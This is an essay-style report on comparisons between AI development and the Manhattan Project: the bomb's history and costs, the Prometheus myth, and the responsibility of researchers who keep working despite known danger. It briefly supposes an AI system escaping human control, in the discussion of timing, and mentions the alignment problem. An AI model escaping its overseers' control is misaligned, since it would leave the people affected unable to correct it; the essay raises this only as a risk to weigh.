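# Comparing AI Development with the Manhattan Project: Oppenheimer, Prometheus and the Uses of an Analogy

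## The Manhattan Project and the meaning of the comparison

The Manhattan Project was the programme of 1942 to 1946 in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves of the US Army Corps of Engineers ran it, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the weapons. Politicians, commentators and AI executives have compared the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to the project since Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* came out in July 2023, and they did so again during the alarm over AI in September 2026. Some make the comparison to warn the public, while others make it because they want the state to build AI with the same speed and money. Critics reject it altogether because they think it flatters the AI companies.

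### From fission to the arms race

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process now called fission. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the theory within weeks. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Such a reaction can make a lump of metal explode with the force of thousands of tons of TNT. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret, but the discovery of fission made the idea much easier to have. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), three physicists, including Oppenheimer, thought of it independently within about a week. French scientists published the key measurement in April 1939, and a week later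 German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

Fear of a German bomb drove the push to build an atomic weapon. In August 1939 Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner drafted a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, urging President Franklin Roosevelt to secure uranium and speed up research. Roosevelt set up a small committee under Lyman Briggs, a government scientist, but it spent little and achieved little. The British moved faster. Early in 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both then in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, a rare form of the element. Their estimate was far too low (the Hiroshima bomb held 64 kilograms of enriched uranium), but earlier estimates had run to tons, which would have made a bomb too heavy to deliver by air. A fuller British report reached Washington in 1941, but Briggs locked it in a safe. Mark Oliphant, an Australian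 physicist working with the British, flew over to find out why nobody had replied and persuaded the leading American physicists to press for action. Roosevelt approved a bigger effort that October, and Groves took charge in September 1942. By Ord's figures, the US government spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three.

Most of that effort went into making the explosive material. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it took enormous plants, which Groves built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, a newly discovered element that can also sustain a chain reaction. The scientists at Los Alamos designed a simple weapon that fired one piece of uranium into another down a gun barrel. This design would not have worked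 with plutonium, which starts to react too early, so they had to develop implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides.

Germany surrendered in May 1945 without having come close to a bomb. Its physicists had explored the idea, but its government never committed the resources to build one. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that the American bomb had meanwhile changed from a deterrent against Germany to a weapon to use on Japan, and that few of the people in charge questioned the change. On 16 July 1945, after physicists had satisfied themselves that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, the project detonated a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on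 Nagasaki on 9 August, over the protests of some of the project's own scientists. Japan surrendered within days. Ord puts the death toll at Hiroshima at 70,000 immediately and 140,000 within five months, and the toll at Nagasaki at about 60 percent of that.

The American monopoly lasted four years. Soviet agents had worked inside the project, and one of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on a detailed account of the implosion bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. It tested its own bomb in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. By then both superpowers had the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses nuclear fusion.

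Oppenheimer remained involved in these arguments for the rest of his life, and for some years he was central to them. In 1947 he became director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and chairman of the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the project's work. He pressed for international control of atomic energy by a body with authority over all states, and he opposed building the hydrogen bomb, partly on ethical grounds. In 1954 the commission revoked his security clearance after a hearing into his opinions and past communist associations. He continued to lecture and write, received the government's Enrico Fermi Award in 1963, and died in 1967. The US government annulled the 1954 decision in 2022.

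### How big it was

The popular story of the bomb is mostly about physicists at Los Alamos. The accounts suggest a different picture. These are the costs up to the end of 1945, about $1.89 billion in the money of the day, from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*:

| Where the money went | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium separation) | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 21% |
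| Raw materials, mostly uranium | 5% |
| Heavy-water plants (a back-up for the reactors) | 1% |
| Los Alamos | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for 84 percent of the project's spending. Adding the raw materials and the heavy-water plants brings the figure to just over 90 percent, which probably explains why some histories give "over 80" and others "over 90". Nearly three-quarters of the total went to construction rather than operations. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, concludes that the bomb was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of scientific research. Oppenheimer made a similar point to Congress in 1945, saying that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

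The workforce peaked in June 1944 at nearly 130,000 people, counting 125,310 contractors' employees and several thousand soldiers. People quit constantly, and at Hanford a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month, so the total over the whole war was much higher. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about half a million people had worked on it by the end of the war, roughly one American in 250. Most had no idea what they were making. The country could afford the project, since spending in the peak year came to about 0.4 percent of national output, and Ord reckons the entire cost at nine days of American war spending.

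### Four comparisons under one name

In this report, an AI company is a firm, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable models. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future even if people survive. A general-purpose technology is one with many uses across the economy, such as electricity.

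With those terms in hand, "AI is like the Manhattan Project" can still mean at least four different things.

The comparison can be a claim about people. Oppenheimer and his colleagues understood before almost anyone else what they were making, and they had to decide what they owed to everyone who did not. An "Oppenheimer moment", a phrase that spread through Nolan's interviews in July 2023, is the point at which the makers of a powerful technology confront what it may do. AI researchers could be at such a point regardless of who pays them or how many of them there are.

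Politicians who call for "a Manhattan Project for AI" are usually thinking of how the original was organised. They want a crash programme, with government money concentrated on reaching one technical goal as fast as possible. The Department of Energy (2010) describes the project as the organisational model for American "big science" after the war. The comparison has also become a cliché. In his essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Wellerstein found calls for new Manhattan Projects on cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. He complains that the people making these calls seldom want what the original involved. Officials kept Congress uninformed, the project cost five times the $400 million that Roosevelt's science adviser had first guessed, and secrecy prevented almost all debate about the consequences.

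The comparison can also be about the product, in which case advanced AI is said to resemble the bomb itself, above all in how much harm it could do. Discussions of existential risk use the comparison in this sense. The obvious objection is that a bomb is a weapon with one use, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. Ord thinks the history is well worth studying, but he grants this point at the outset and adds that companies may play a larger part this time than competing national programmes.

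The last comparison concerns the arms race that followed the Manhattan Project and the attempts to stop it. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, which failed. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the plan for lessons about powerful technologies. In the abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), they conclude that radical schemes of control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical".

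Any of these claims can be true without the others. Someone who thinks AI is as dangerous as the bomb may oppose a crash programme for that reason, and someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may still expect the United States and China to race. Speakers make a mistake when they win agreement to one comparison and then draw a conclusion from another, as in "AI is as powerful as the bomb, so the government should build it first". The first half is about the product and the second is about the organisation, so the conclusion needs a separate argument.

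### When an analogy supports a conclusion

Someone who argues from analogy notes that two things are alike in some respects and infers that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other. Counting the likenesses does not show how strong the argument is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) includes an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", said of lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody infers that lines of equal length do too, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock.

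The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two conditions that an analogy must meet to support a conclusion. In the familiar case, the features that the two cases share must be clearly connected to the feature that the argument carries over to the new case. The new case must also not differ in anything that connection depends on. Even an analogy that meets both conditions often shows only that an idea deserves to be taken seriously.

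The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* made a similarly careful comparison in 2009, when some policymakers wanted a Manhattan Project for energy. It found that money alone explained little. Over 35 years, the federal government had spent $118 billion in 2008 dollars on energy research, more than five times the cost of the bomb, with results that most people judged less successful. The government had spread the money thinly, but there were also more fundamental differences. The Manhattan Project had one clear goal and one customer, the government, whereas energy researchers had to serve several goals that sometimes conflicted, and their inventions' success would depend on private buyers.

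The AI version of the argument is that the Manhattan Project succeeded because the state concentrated talent and money, so AI needs the same. The claim about the Manhattan Project supports the claim about AI only if all of the following are true.

1. State concentration really did produce the bomb. The history supports this fairly well. Briggs's committee got almost nowhere, and then three years of heavy spending yielded two quite different bombs at nearly the same moment. Germany had able physicists, no industrial programme and no bomb. But the state could not simply buy the talent. Ord notes that first-rate scientists were scarce at any price, and that the United States had many of them partly because Hitler had driven them out of Europe.

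2. AI is short of something that the state can supply. No company in 1942 would have built Oak Ridge for profit, since there was no market for atom bombs. Private investors already pay for AI on a huge scale, so an advocate has to say what public money would add.

3. Money can remove the main obstacle. Ord separates "insight", the sudden progress that a few gifted people make, from "grind", the steady progress that cash and labour make. Separating uranium was largely grind. Implosion needed insight, and he doubts it would have been ready in time without three particular experts. If AGI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, a bigger budget will help less than it did at Oak Ridge.

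4. There is one goal, and people will know when they have reached it. Everyone at Trinity could see that the bomb worked. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI.

5. There is good reason to hurry. Fear of a German bomb supplied the reason in 1942, and the fear was mistaken. The word "needs" in the AI argument quietly assumes a comparable threat, which somebody has to demonstrate.

6. "Success" means the same thing in both cases. Groves had to deliver a weapon that exploded, before the war ended. If success in AI also means a system that people can keep under control, his project is a precedent for the speed and not for the control.

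An advocate may be able to defend every item on that list, but most of them require evidence about AI that the history of the bomb cannot provide.

The same test also rules out some objections to the comparison. Ord argues from Soviet espionage that even an AI laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas to rivals within about two months to two years, so safety research cannot wait until just before a breakthrough. The objection that AI is not a bomb fails because his argument is about secrets, and software designs are secrets too. A better objection is that Soviet spies had unusual advantages, such as many Western sympathisers with communism. Ord partly accepts this but still expects spying to work.

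## The Prometheus myth, from atomic physicists to AI developers

Ord's argument about espionage relies only on facts about laboratories and secrets, but comparisons between AI researchers and Oppenheimer the man tend to draw on the Greek myth of Prometheus. In the best-known version, Prometheus steals fire from the gods, gives it to humanity and suffers terribly for it. Writers use the Prometheus framing when they describe scientists as people who took a godlike power for humanity and must suffer or answer for it.

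Calling someone Prometheus implies, without argument, that the technology is as momentous as fire and that punishment will follow. But ancient authors disagreed about what Prometheus gave and who suffered for it, so the choice of version matters when a writer applies the myth to AI.

### The ancient versions

Hesiod, a Greek poet of about 700 BC, told the story twice, and Toronto Metropolitan University's *Prometheus & Pandora* sets the two versions side by side. In the *Theogony*, gods and mortals are dividing a slaughtered bull for a meal when Prometheus tries to cheat Zeus by hiding the bones under a layer of shining fat. Zeus sees through the trick but takes the bones anyway, and in revenge he withholds fire from mortals. They evidently had fire before the quarrel, so Prometheus is restoring it to them when he steals it in a hollow fennel stalk. Zeus chains him up and sends an eagle to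 eat his liver, which grows back every night, until the hero Heracles kills the eagle and frees him.

Zeus also punishes the humans by having the gods make the first woman, whom Hesiod describes as a plague on men. In *Works and Days* her name is Pandora, and Zeus sends her to Prometheus's brother Epimetheus. The brothers' names mean roughly "forethought" and "afterthought". Prometheus has warned his brother never to accept a gift from Zeus, but Epimetheus takes her in and understands only when it is too late. She opens a jar, disease and sorrow spread across the world, and only Hope stays inside. Most of the punishment for the theft of fire therefore falls on people who had no part in it. Hesiod's moral is that nobody can outwit Zeus.

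Prometheus is much more of a hero in *Prometheus Bound*, a tragedy attributed to Aeschylus, though most modern scholars think someone else wrote it. Zeus is a new tyrant who means to wipe out humanity and start again, and only Prometheus opposes him. Prometheus's gift is also far bigger. He claims to have taught people to build houses, read the stars, count, write, tame animals, sail, mix medicines, tell the future and find metals, and says that every human art comes from him. He also stopped mortals from foreseeing their own doom by planting "blind hopes" in them.

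Critics disagree about whether those hopes were good for people. The chorus calls them a great benefit, and *The Mortal Condition and "Blind Hopes" in the Prometheus Bound* finds the passage apparently favourable to hope, which is unusual in early Greek poetry. The Dispatch's *To Understand 'Oppenheimer,' Look Back at Prometheus* is more critical, saying that Prometheus encouraged people to forget their proper place. It adds that he taught them divination, and that an oracle later drives a girl called Io out of her home. The favourable reading has clearer support in the play, since no character objects to the chorus's praise.

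Plato's *Protagoras* has the version of the myth most useful for thinking about technology. Protagoras, who taught civic virtue for money, tells how the gods ordered the brothers Epimetheus and Prometheus to equip the newly made animals. Epimetheus hands out hooves, fur and speed, and has nothing left for humans. Prometheus makes up for the mistake by stealing fire and the crafts of Hephaestus and Athena. He cannot steal political wisdom, because Zeus keeps it in a guarded citadel.

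In this story, humans can make shoes and houses but cannot live together. Wild animals kill them when they live apart, and when they gather in cities for safety, they wrong one another and scatter again. Zeus fears they will die out and sends Hermes to bring them justice and reverence. Hermes asks whether to give these to a few specialists, as with medicine. Zeus tells him to give everyone a share, since cities cannot survive otherwise. Protagoras uses this to explain why the Athenians take advice on carpentry only from carpenters but listen to anyone on politics.

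### From Franklin's lightning to Nolan's film

European writers were calling scientists Prometheus by the eighteenth century. Benjamin Franklin had shown that lightning was electrical, which led to the lightning rod, and Immanuel Kant called him the Prometheus of modern times. Kant was writing about earthquakes in 1756, soon after one had destroyed Lisbon, and he used Franklin as an example of human boldness that goes well beyond human ability, though he was wrong about lightning rods at least. An exhibition on *Frankenstein* at Princeton University instead presents the title as praise, alongside a picture of a heroic Franklin taking a dangerous charge for the sake of knowledge.

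Mary Shelley's 1818 novel *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus* draws on a different strand of the myth, found in Ovid, in which Prometheus shapes the first humans out of clay. Victor Frankenstein makes a living being, recoils from it and abandons it, and the creature goes on to kill people he loves. In Hesiod, Aeschylus and Plato, by contrast, fire is a tool with no will of its own. The difference matters greatly for AI because many of the people who fear advanced AI fear a system that acts for itself. The columnist Peggy Noonan has preferred Frankenstein to Oppenheimer as a comparison for a similar reason. Watermolen, in *Frankenheimer, or The American Prometheus*, recalls leaving the cinema with Frankenstein in mind even after Nolan's film about Oppenheimer.

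The Dispatch notes that Goethe, Percy Shelley, Marx and Nietzsche all made Prometheus a symbol of free-thinking resistance. Within weeks of the bomb, TIME applied the myth to physicists. Its special section on the atomic age, in the issue of 20 August 1945, recalled the eagle tearing "the price of fire" from Prometheus's liver. The section pictured "kindly physicists" handing the atom to plain people and leaving them to decide who owned it. Its examples of plain people were Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, the leaders of the United States and Britain.

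In September the *Scientific Monthly* announced that "modern Prometheans have raided Mount Olympus again" and had come back with the thunderbolts of Zeus. The writer meant physicists in general, and changed the myth. Prometheus does not steal the thunderbolt in any of the three ancient versions, and Zeus uses it against him at the end of *Prometheus Bound*. Oppenheimer also used the myth, saying in a 1946 lecture that the first explosion had made the scientists think of Prometheus and of people's deep sense of guilt about their new powers.

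The name became attached to Oppenheimer in particular through *American Prometheus* (2005), the biography by Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin on which Nolan based his film. The editor rejected the working title, *Oppie*, and Bird's wife, Susan Goldmark, suggested Prometheus. The book opens with two epigraphs, which MovieMaker quoted. One is the *Scientific Monthly* sentence (MovieMaker credits it to *Scientific American*). The other comes from *The Library*, an ancient handbook of myths, in which Zeus keeps Prometheus nailed to a mountain for many years.

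Bird has explained the title *American Prometheus* in two ways. In the preface, he and Sherwin write that Oppenheimer gave people atomic fire, and that when he then tried to control it, "the powers-that-be, like Zeus, rose up in anger to punish him". At the book's launch, according to Greek Reporter (2023), Bird said that the punishment was for "stealing fire from the gods". Only the first explanation, in which the offence is trying to control the fire, fits what happened to Oppenheimer.

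Nolan's opening text is closer to what Bird said at the launch. In it, Prometheus is punished for eternity for stealing fire, although in Hesiod Heracles frees him, and in the tragedy he knows that a rescuer will come. The text also leaves out Zeus. The Dispatch finds this significant because Nolan blames Oppenheimer's fall partly on Lewis Strauss, the official who brought it about, and partly on Oppenheimer's own lapses of judgment. Later in the film, the physicist Niels Bohr calls Oppenheimer an American Prometheus who has given people "the power to destroy themselves", a line quoted in The Beachcomber's *Oppenheimer Confronts the Consequences of His Own Creation* (2023).

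### Theft, gift, foresight and punishment

Parts of the Prometheus myth can be checked against the facts to judge how well it describes a situation, although no myth can show that something will happen.

The theft is the part of the myth that fits the atomic physicists worst. Hahn and Strassmann had found fission by ordinary research, and the American government ordered the bomb, paid for it and owned it. *General Groves invented the atomic bomb, not Oppenheimer* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) credits the general who ran the project. The real thieves were the spies who passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union. Few people would compare Klaus Fuchs, one of those spies, to Prometheus, although he too was punished for his theft and spent nine years in a British prison.

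Nobody was keeping machine intelligence from humanity either. Writers and artists whose work went into the training data have accused AI companies of theft, but in the myth's terms that would put humans in the position of the gods Prometheus stole from. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books.

AI fits the myth's idea of a gift much better than the bomb does. In the tragedy, Prometheus calls fire a teacher in every art, and his list of what people gained from him reads like a description of a general-purpose technology. AI systems write, calculate and help with medicine, whereas the bomb had no such range of uses. Bird and Sherwin write that Oppenheimer "gave us atomic fire", but he gave it in secret to the US Army, which used it to destroy two cities. AI companies mostly sell access to their systems, so "gift" is not quite the right word,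 although some developers let anyone download their models free of charge.

Foresight is harder to judge, partly because the mythical Prometheus contradicts himself about it. In the tragedy he boasts that no suffering can come upon him unforeseen, but later admits that he never expected such a punishment. Oppenheimer's foresight had gaps too. He supported using the bomb on Japan because he believed it might end all wars. Cosmonaut's *The Double Tragedy of Nolan's 'Oppenheimer'* (2023) describes the film's hero as a man who knew only some of the consequences when he began, and whose own hubris and naivety brought him down.

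AI developers have given their warnings early. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that if the technology goes wrong "it can go quite wrong". Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's systems, left Google that May and said that part of him regretted his life's work. These warnings express fears that other experts in the field do not share, whereas Prometheus relied on prophecy. The comparison is also less flattering than it looks, because Prometheus says that he did wrong knowingly and of his own will. People who foresee a disaster and carry on are more to blame than people who never saw it coming, so publicizing its worries does not excuse a company.

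The United States made Oppenheimer a celebrity for giving humanity the bomb. His punishment followed a 1954 hearing about his loyalty and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Zeus was angry that mortals had fire at all, whereas the US government wanted a more powerful weapon. An earlier part of the tragedy's plot, which the film's opening text leaves out, is a closer match. Prometheus, like Oppenheimer, had served the power that turned on him. He had helped Zeus to win his throne, and he complains that tyrants have a disease that stops them trusting their friends.

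AI developers have done very well so far. Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, won Nobel prizes in 2024, and several founders of AI companies have become billionaires. Altman came closest to a fall when OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, but no government was behind it and he was back within days. Technology companies now use the name Prometheus without apparent unease. Meta chose it for a giant data centre in Ohio, and in 2025 Jeff Bezos became joint head of an AI company named Project Prometheus.

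The modern retellings also omit the punishment that Zeus inflicts on humanity in Hesiod, which ought to interest the public more than any other part of the story. The Prometheus framing directs sympathy to the punished inventor, but the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki suffered far more from the bomb than Oppenheimer did. If AI goes badly wrong, most of its victims will be people who had no say in building it.

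### Prometheus in the argument about AI

Around the time of the film's release, Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, wrote about Prometheus's punishment in *An 'Oppenheimer Moment' For The Progenitors Of AI*. He wrote that Oppenheimer "hacked the secret of nuclear fire from the gods", and compared him with Altman, who had wondered whether he had done "something really bad" with ChatGPT. Altman had just told AI scientists in Beijing that controlling advanced AI would take the best minds from around the world. Gardels feared that anti-Chinese feeling in Washington would do to Altman what anti-communism had done to Oppenheimer, and he called this "the other Oppenheimer moment".

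Gardels is right that the state punished Oppenheimer for wanting to share control with an adversary. As a forecast, though, his comparison has not held up, because Altman has moved closer to his government's position instead of opposing its plans as Oppenheimer did. In July 2024 Altman argued in the *Washington Post* for an American-led coalition to keep authoritarian governments from dominating AI, and in January 2025 he appeared at the White House with President Trump to announce a huge data-centre venture.

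Gardels also takes up the historian Yuval Noah Harari's idea that humans have now become the gods and that their "inorganic offspring" may one day displace them. This puts humanity in the place of Zeus. Another plot in *Prometheus Bound* fits this view much better than the theft of fire does. Zeus, who overthrew his own father, is planning a marriage that will give him a son mightier than himself. Only Prometheus knows which marriage it is, and he will not tell until Zeus releases him.

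Nicholas Dirks, the president of the New York Academy of Sciences, casts far more people as Prometheus. In *Ambivalence Over AI*, published in Undark, he argues that Oppenheimer's mixed feelings about his work are the story of modern science, and concludes that "we are all Prometheus now". He wants neutral, international bodies in which scientists, philosophers, business leaders, regulators and community groups agree on common goals and rules. He sees no chance of pausing AI development, let alone reversing it.

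One can accept Dirks's proposal and still doubt the slogan. Most people did not develop AI, so their place in the myth is with the mortals. Telling them that they are all Prometheus spreads a responsibility that belongs mainly to a few companies and the governments that let them proceed. Plato's version serves Dirks's purpose better, because in it humans have technical skill before they have political wisdom, and the remedy is to give everyone a share in justice. However, it is not an encouraging precedent, because the humans in Plato's story never work out the remedy themselves and Zeus has to send it.

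Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, dismisses the Prometheus myth in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He treats the myth and *Frankenstein* as expressions of one old fear, that the technology people create will rise up and destroy them. He allows that the fear may once have been useful, since fire can burn down a city. But he objects that such stories leave out the much greater good that fire did, and that they inflame people when they should be analysing the risks.

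Andreessen is right that an old story is not evidence of danger, but a fear can be old and still be correct about a new machine. He also attributes to the Prometheus myth a rebellion that Mary Shelley added. Fire does not rise up against anyone in Hesiod, Aeschylus or Plato. Andreessen could have claimed Aeschylus's Prometheus as an ally, since he believes that technical knowledge rescued humanity from misery and that only a tyrant would hold it back.

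In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Human Beings", 1956), the German philosopher Günther Anders described a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. Engineers can build a bomb that kills a hundred thousand people, but nobody can picture that many deaths or grieve in proportion to them. Utopians used to imagine more than they could produce, but Anders thought that people in the atomic age were producing things whose effects they could not picture. Conscience depends on picturing what one is doing, so it is weakest when the stakes are highest. People in this condition have lost the forethought that gave Prometheus his name and have more in common with Epimetheus. Anders's remedy was to stretch the imagination through deliberate exercise.

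Anders died in 1992, before today's AI companies existed, but the gap he described may be wider for AI than for the bomb. The physicists at Los Alamos could calculate roughly what their explosion would do, even if they could not feel it. AI developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and find out by testing it after training.

AI developers can reply that they have imagined the worst, since many of them have publicly warned about human extinction. Anders would probably have answered that signing a statement about extinction is not the same as imagining it, and that people who had really imagined it would not return to work the next morning. That answer makes his theory too easy to defend, because Anders offers no way to tell whether a developer who carries on has failed to picture the danger or has pictured it quite well and decided that stopping alone would only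 leave the work to somebody more careless.

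## The view that AI researchers stand where Oppenheimer stood

A developer who has a fairly clear idea of the danger and keeps working anyway is in much the same position as Oppenheimer at Los Alamos. Many people who compare AI with the Manhattan Project are making only this point.

In the strongest version of this argument, people who knowingly help build something that could cause a catastrophe are partly responsible for what it does, even if others give the orders. They also understand the danger before the public does, so for a while hardly anyone else can raise the alarm. On this view, they should act before the technology works, when they have the most influence because whoever wants it still needs them. The US Army badly needed the Los Alamos physicists in June 1945. By mid-August it had two working designs, the factories to supply them and a victory, so it could ignore the physicists'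 opinions.

This holds even if disaster is unlikely. An engineer who thinks a new bridge has a one in fifty chance of falling down has to speak up before it opens, and could not excuse staying silent by saying it would probably be fine.

The usual reply is that somebody else would do the work anyway. That may well be true, but it only affects how much difference one refusal would make. A getaway driver is still guilty even if the gang could have found another driver. The excuse is also weaker for a whole field than for any one member. If every researcher carries on because the others will, they could have stopped together.

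The point about timing is arguably stronger for AI than it was for the bomb. A government can keep its bombs in a bunker, but nobody can recall an AI model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. And if an AI system escaped human control, its makers might not get the chance Oppenheimer had to campaign for a treaty afterwards.

### From Wiener's refusal to Hinton's regret

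Norbert Wiener drew this lesson from the bomb less than eighteen months after Hiroshima. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. During the war he had worked on predicting the paths of aircraft so that guns could hit them. When an engineer at an aircraft company asked for a copy of one of his wartime papers, Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that the experience of the atomic scientists had shown that a scientist who does such work puts unlimited power into the hands of the people he least trusts to use it. He did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

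In 1960 Wiener warned in *Science* that learning machines might act too fast for people to intervene, so people had better be sure that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted. AI researchers now call this the alignment problem. Unlike Oppenheimer, Wiener acted before the harm was done, but his refusal to help develop guided missiles did not noticeably delay them.

Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the comparison at much greater length in *Wired* in April 2000. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" was about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, all of which might produce things that copy themselves. He asked why the Los Alamos physicists had kept going after Germany was beaten, and found his answer in the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no. Joy wanted scientists to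 give up some lines of research and to swear something like the doctors' Hippocratic oath. He also noted that governments had developed the dangerous technologies of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new ones for profit, a difference that has grown since.

Neither man persuaded many people who worked on AI. For years, Geoffrey Hinton used the Oppenheimer story to explain why he kept working on AI. At a meeting in London in 2015, according to the *New Yorker*, Hinton said he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

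At his 1954 security hearing, Oppenheimer testified that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after your technical success. He added that it had been that way with the atomic bomb. This plainly expresses the attitude that the argument from responsibility condemns. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to paraphrase the line whenever people asked how he could work on something so dangerous. The paper reported that he no longer did. But he also said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it if he had not.

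Later that month Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nautilus lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the other signatories, so the heads of the leading AI companies had also endorsed the argument's premise.

Charlie Warzel reported in the *Atlantic* that summer that many lower-ranking researchers treated Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) almost as scripture. Oppenheimer is only one of many characters in it. Rhodes also writes at length about Leo Szilard, who tried to keep fission research secret before the war, and Niels Bohr, who went to Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to urge an understanding with the Soviet Union before anyone had a bomb. Szilard and Bohr are better examples of acting in time than Oppenheimer is.

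### Nolan's film and the "Oppenheimer moment"

Nolan's film reached cinemas on 21 July 2023, when all this was recent, though he had finished shooting it before ChatGPT came out. It focuses on Oppenheimer's conscience. In a *Fresh Air* interview included in WNYC's *Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world*, Nolan said he wrote the script in the first person and wanted to put the audience inside Oppenheimer's head. Viewers who work on AI, or worry about it, have easily imagined themselves in Oppenheimer's position.

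Several scenes invite the comparison, most directly the one about the atmosphere. Oppenheimer tells General Groves that the chance of the Trinity test destroying the world is "near zero", and Groves replies that zero would be nice. Nolan has said that this first drew him to the story. In an interview with Mecklin (2023) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he called it "the most dramatic situation in the history of the world", because the scientists could not completely rule out ending all life on Earth and went ahead anyway. The physicists had calculated before the test that the atmosphere would not burn, and Nolan makes more of the remaining doubt than most of them did. Few AI researchers who put a percentage on human extinction would call their number near zero, so in one respect they are in a worse position than the film's Oppenheimer.

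In another scene, set after Hitler's death, some of the Los Alamos scientists meet to discuss whether they should still be making the bomb. Oppenheimer persuades them to continue by arguing that people will not fear the weapon until they understand it, and will not understand it until somebody has used it. OpenAI has long defended releasing its models in stages with a similar argument, that society cannot adapt to something it has not seen. The argument is much stronger for a chatbot than for a bomb, but it gets weaker as the models get more dangerous.

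Nolan told *Fresh Air* that the heart of the film was the "pivot" from the success at Trinity to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. While addressing a cheering crowd at Los Alamos after Hiroshima, Oppenheimer sees the skin peeling from a young woman's face. Later he tells President Truman that he has blood on his hands. Truman replies that the people of Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it.

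Truman's answer is a serious objection to the whole view because it places responsibility on whoever decides to use the technology. But it does not help an AI company much, because a company like OpenAI both builds its models and decides when to release them, whereas the physicists built the bomb and the president decided to drop it.

The physicists Bárbara Cruvinel Santiago and Lindsay Rand (2024), in *Beyond the cinematic feat*, criticise the film for glorifying the Trinity explosion as a scientific feat and not fully conveying the consequences. The audience never sees Hiroshima or Nagasaki, only Oppenheimer's reactions. An "Oppenheimer moment" understood this way is something that happens to a scientist, and it leaves out the people who live with the results.

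Christopher Nolan brought the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" into the debate about AI during the week before his film *Oppenheimer* opened. After a preview in New York, the television journalist Chuck Todd asked him whether people would keep re-examining Oppenheimer. Nolan said he hoped so, and that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this – right now – as their Oppenheimer moment", according to Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an 'Oppenheimer moment'*, which took his words from *Variety*. He said they were looking to history to find out what scientists owe the world when their inventions may have unintended consequences. He told *Fresh Air* nearly the same thing.

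Nolan did not say who these researchers were. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, who spent time inside Anthropic that summer, independently reported that some employees compared themselves to modern-day Oppenheimers, so Nolan was probably describing something real. It is not known how common the comparison was.

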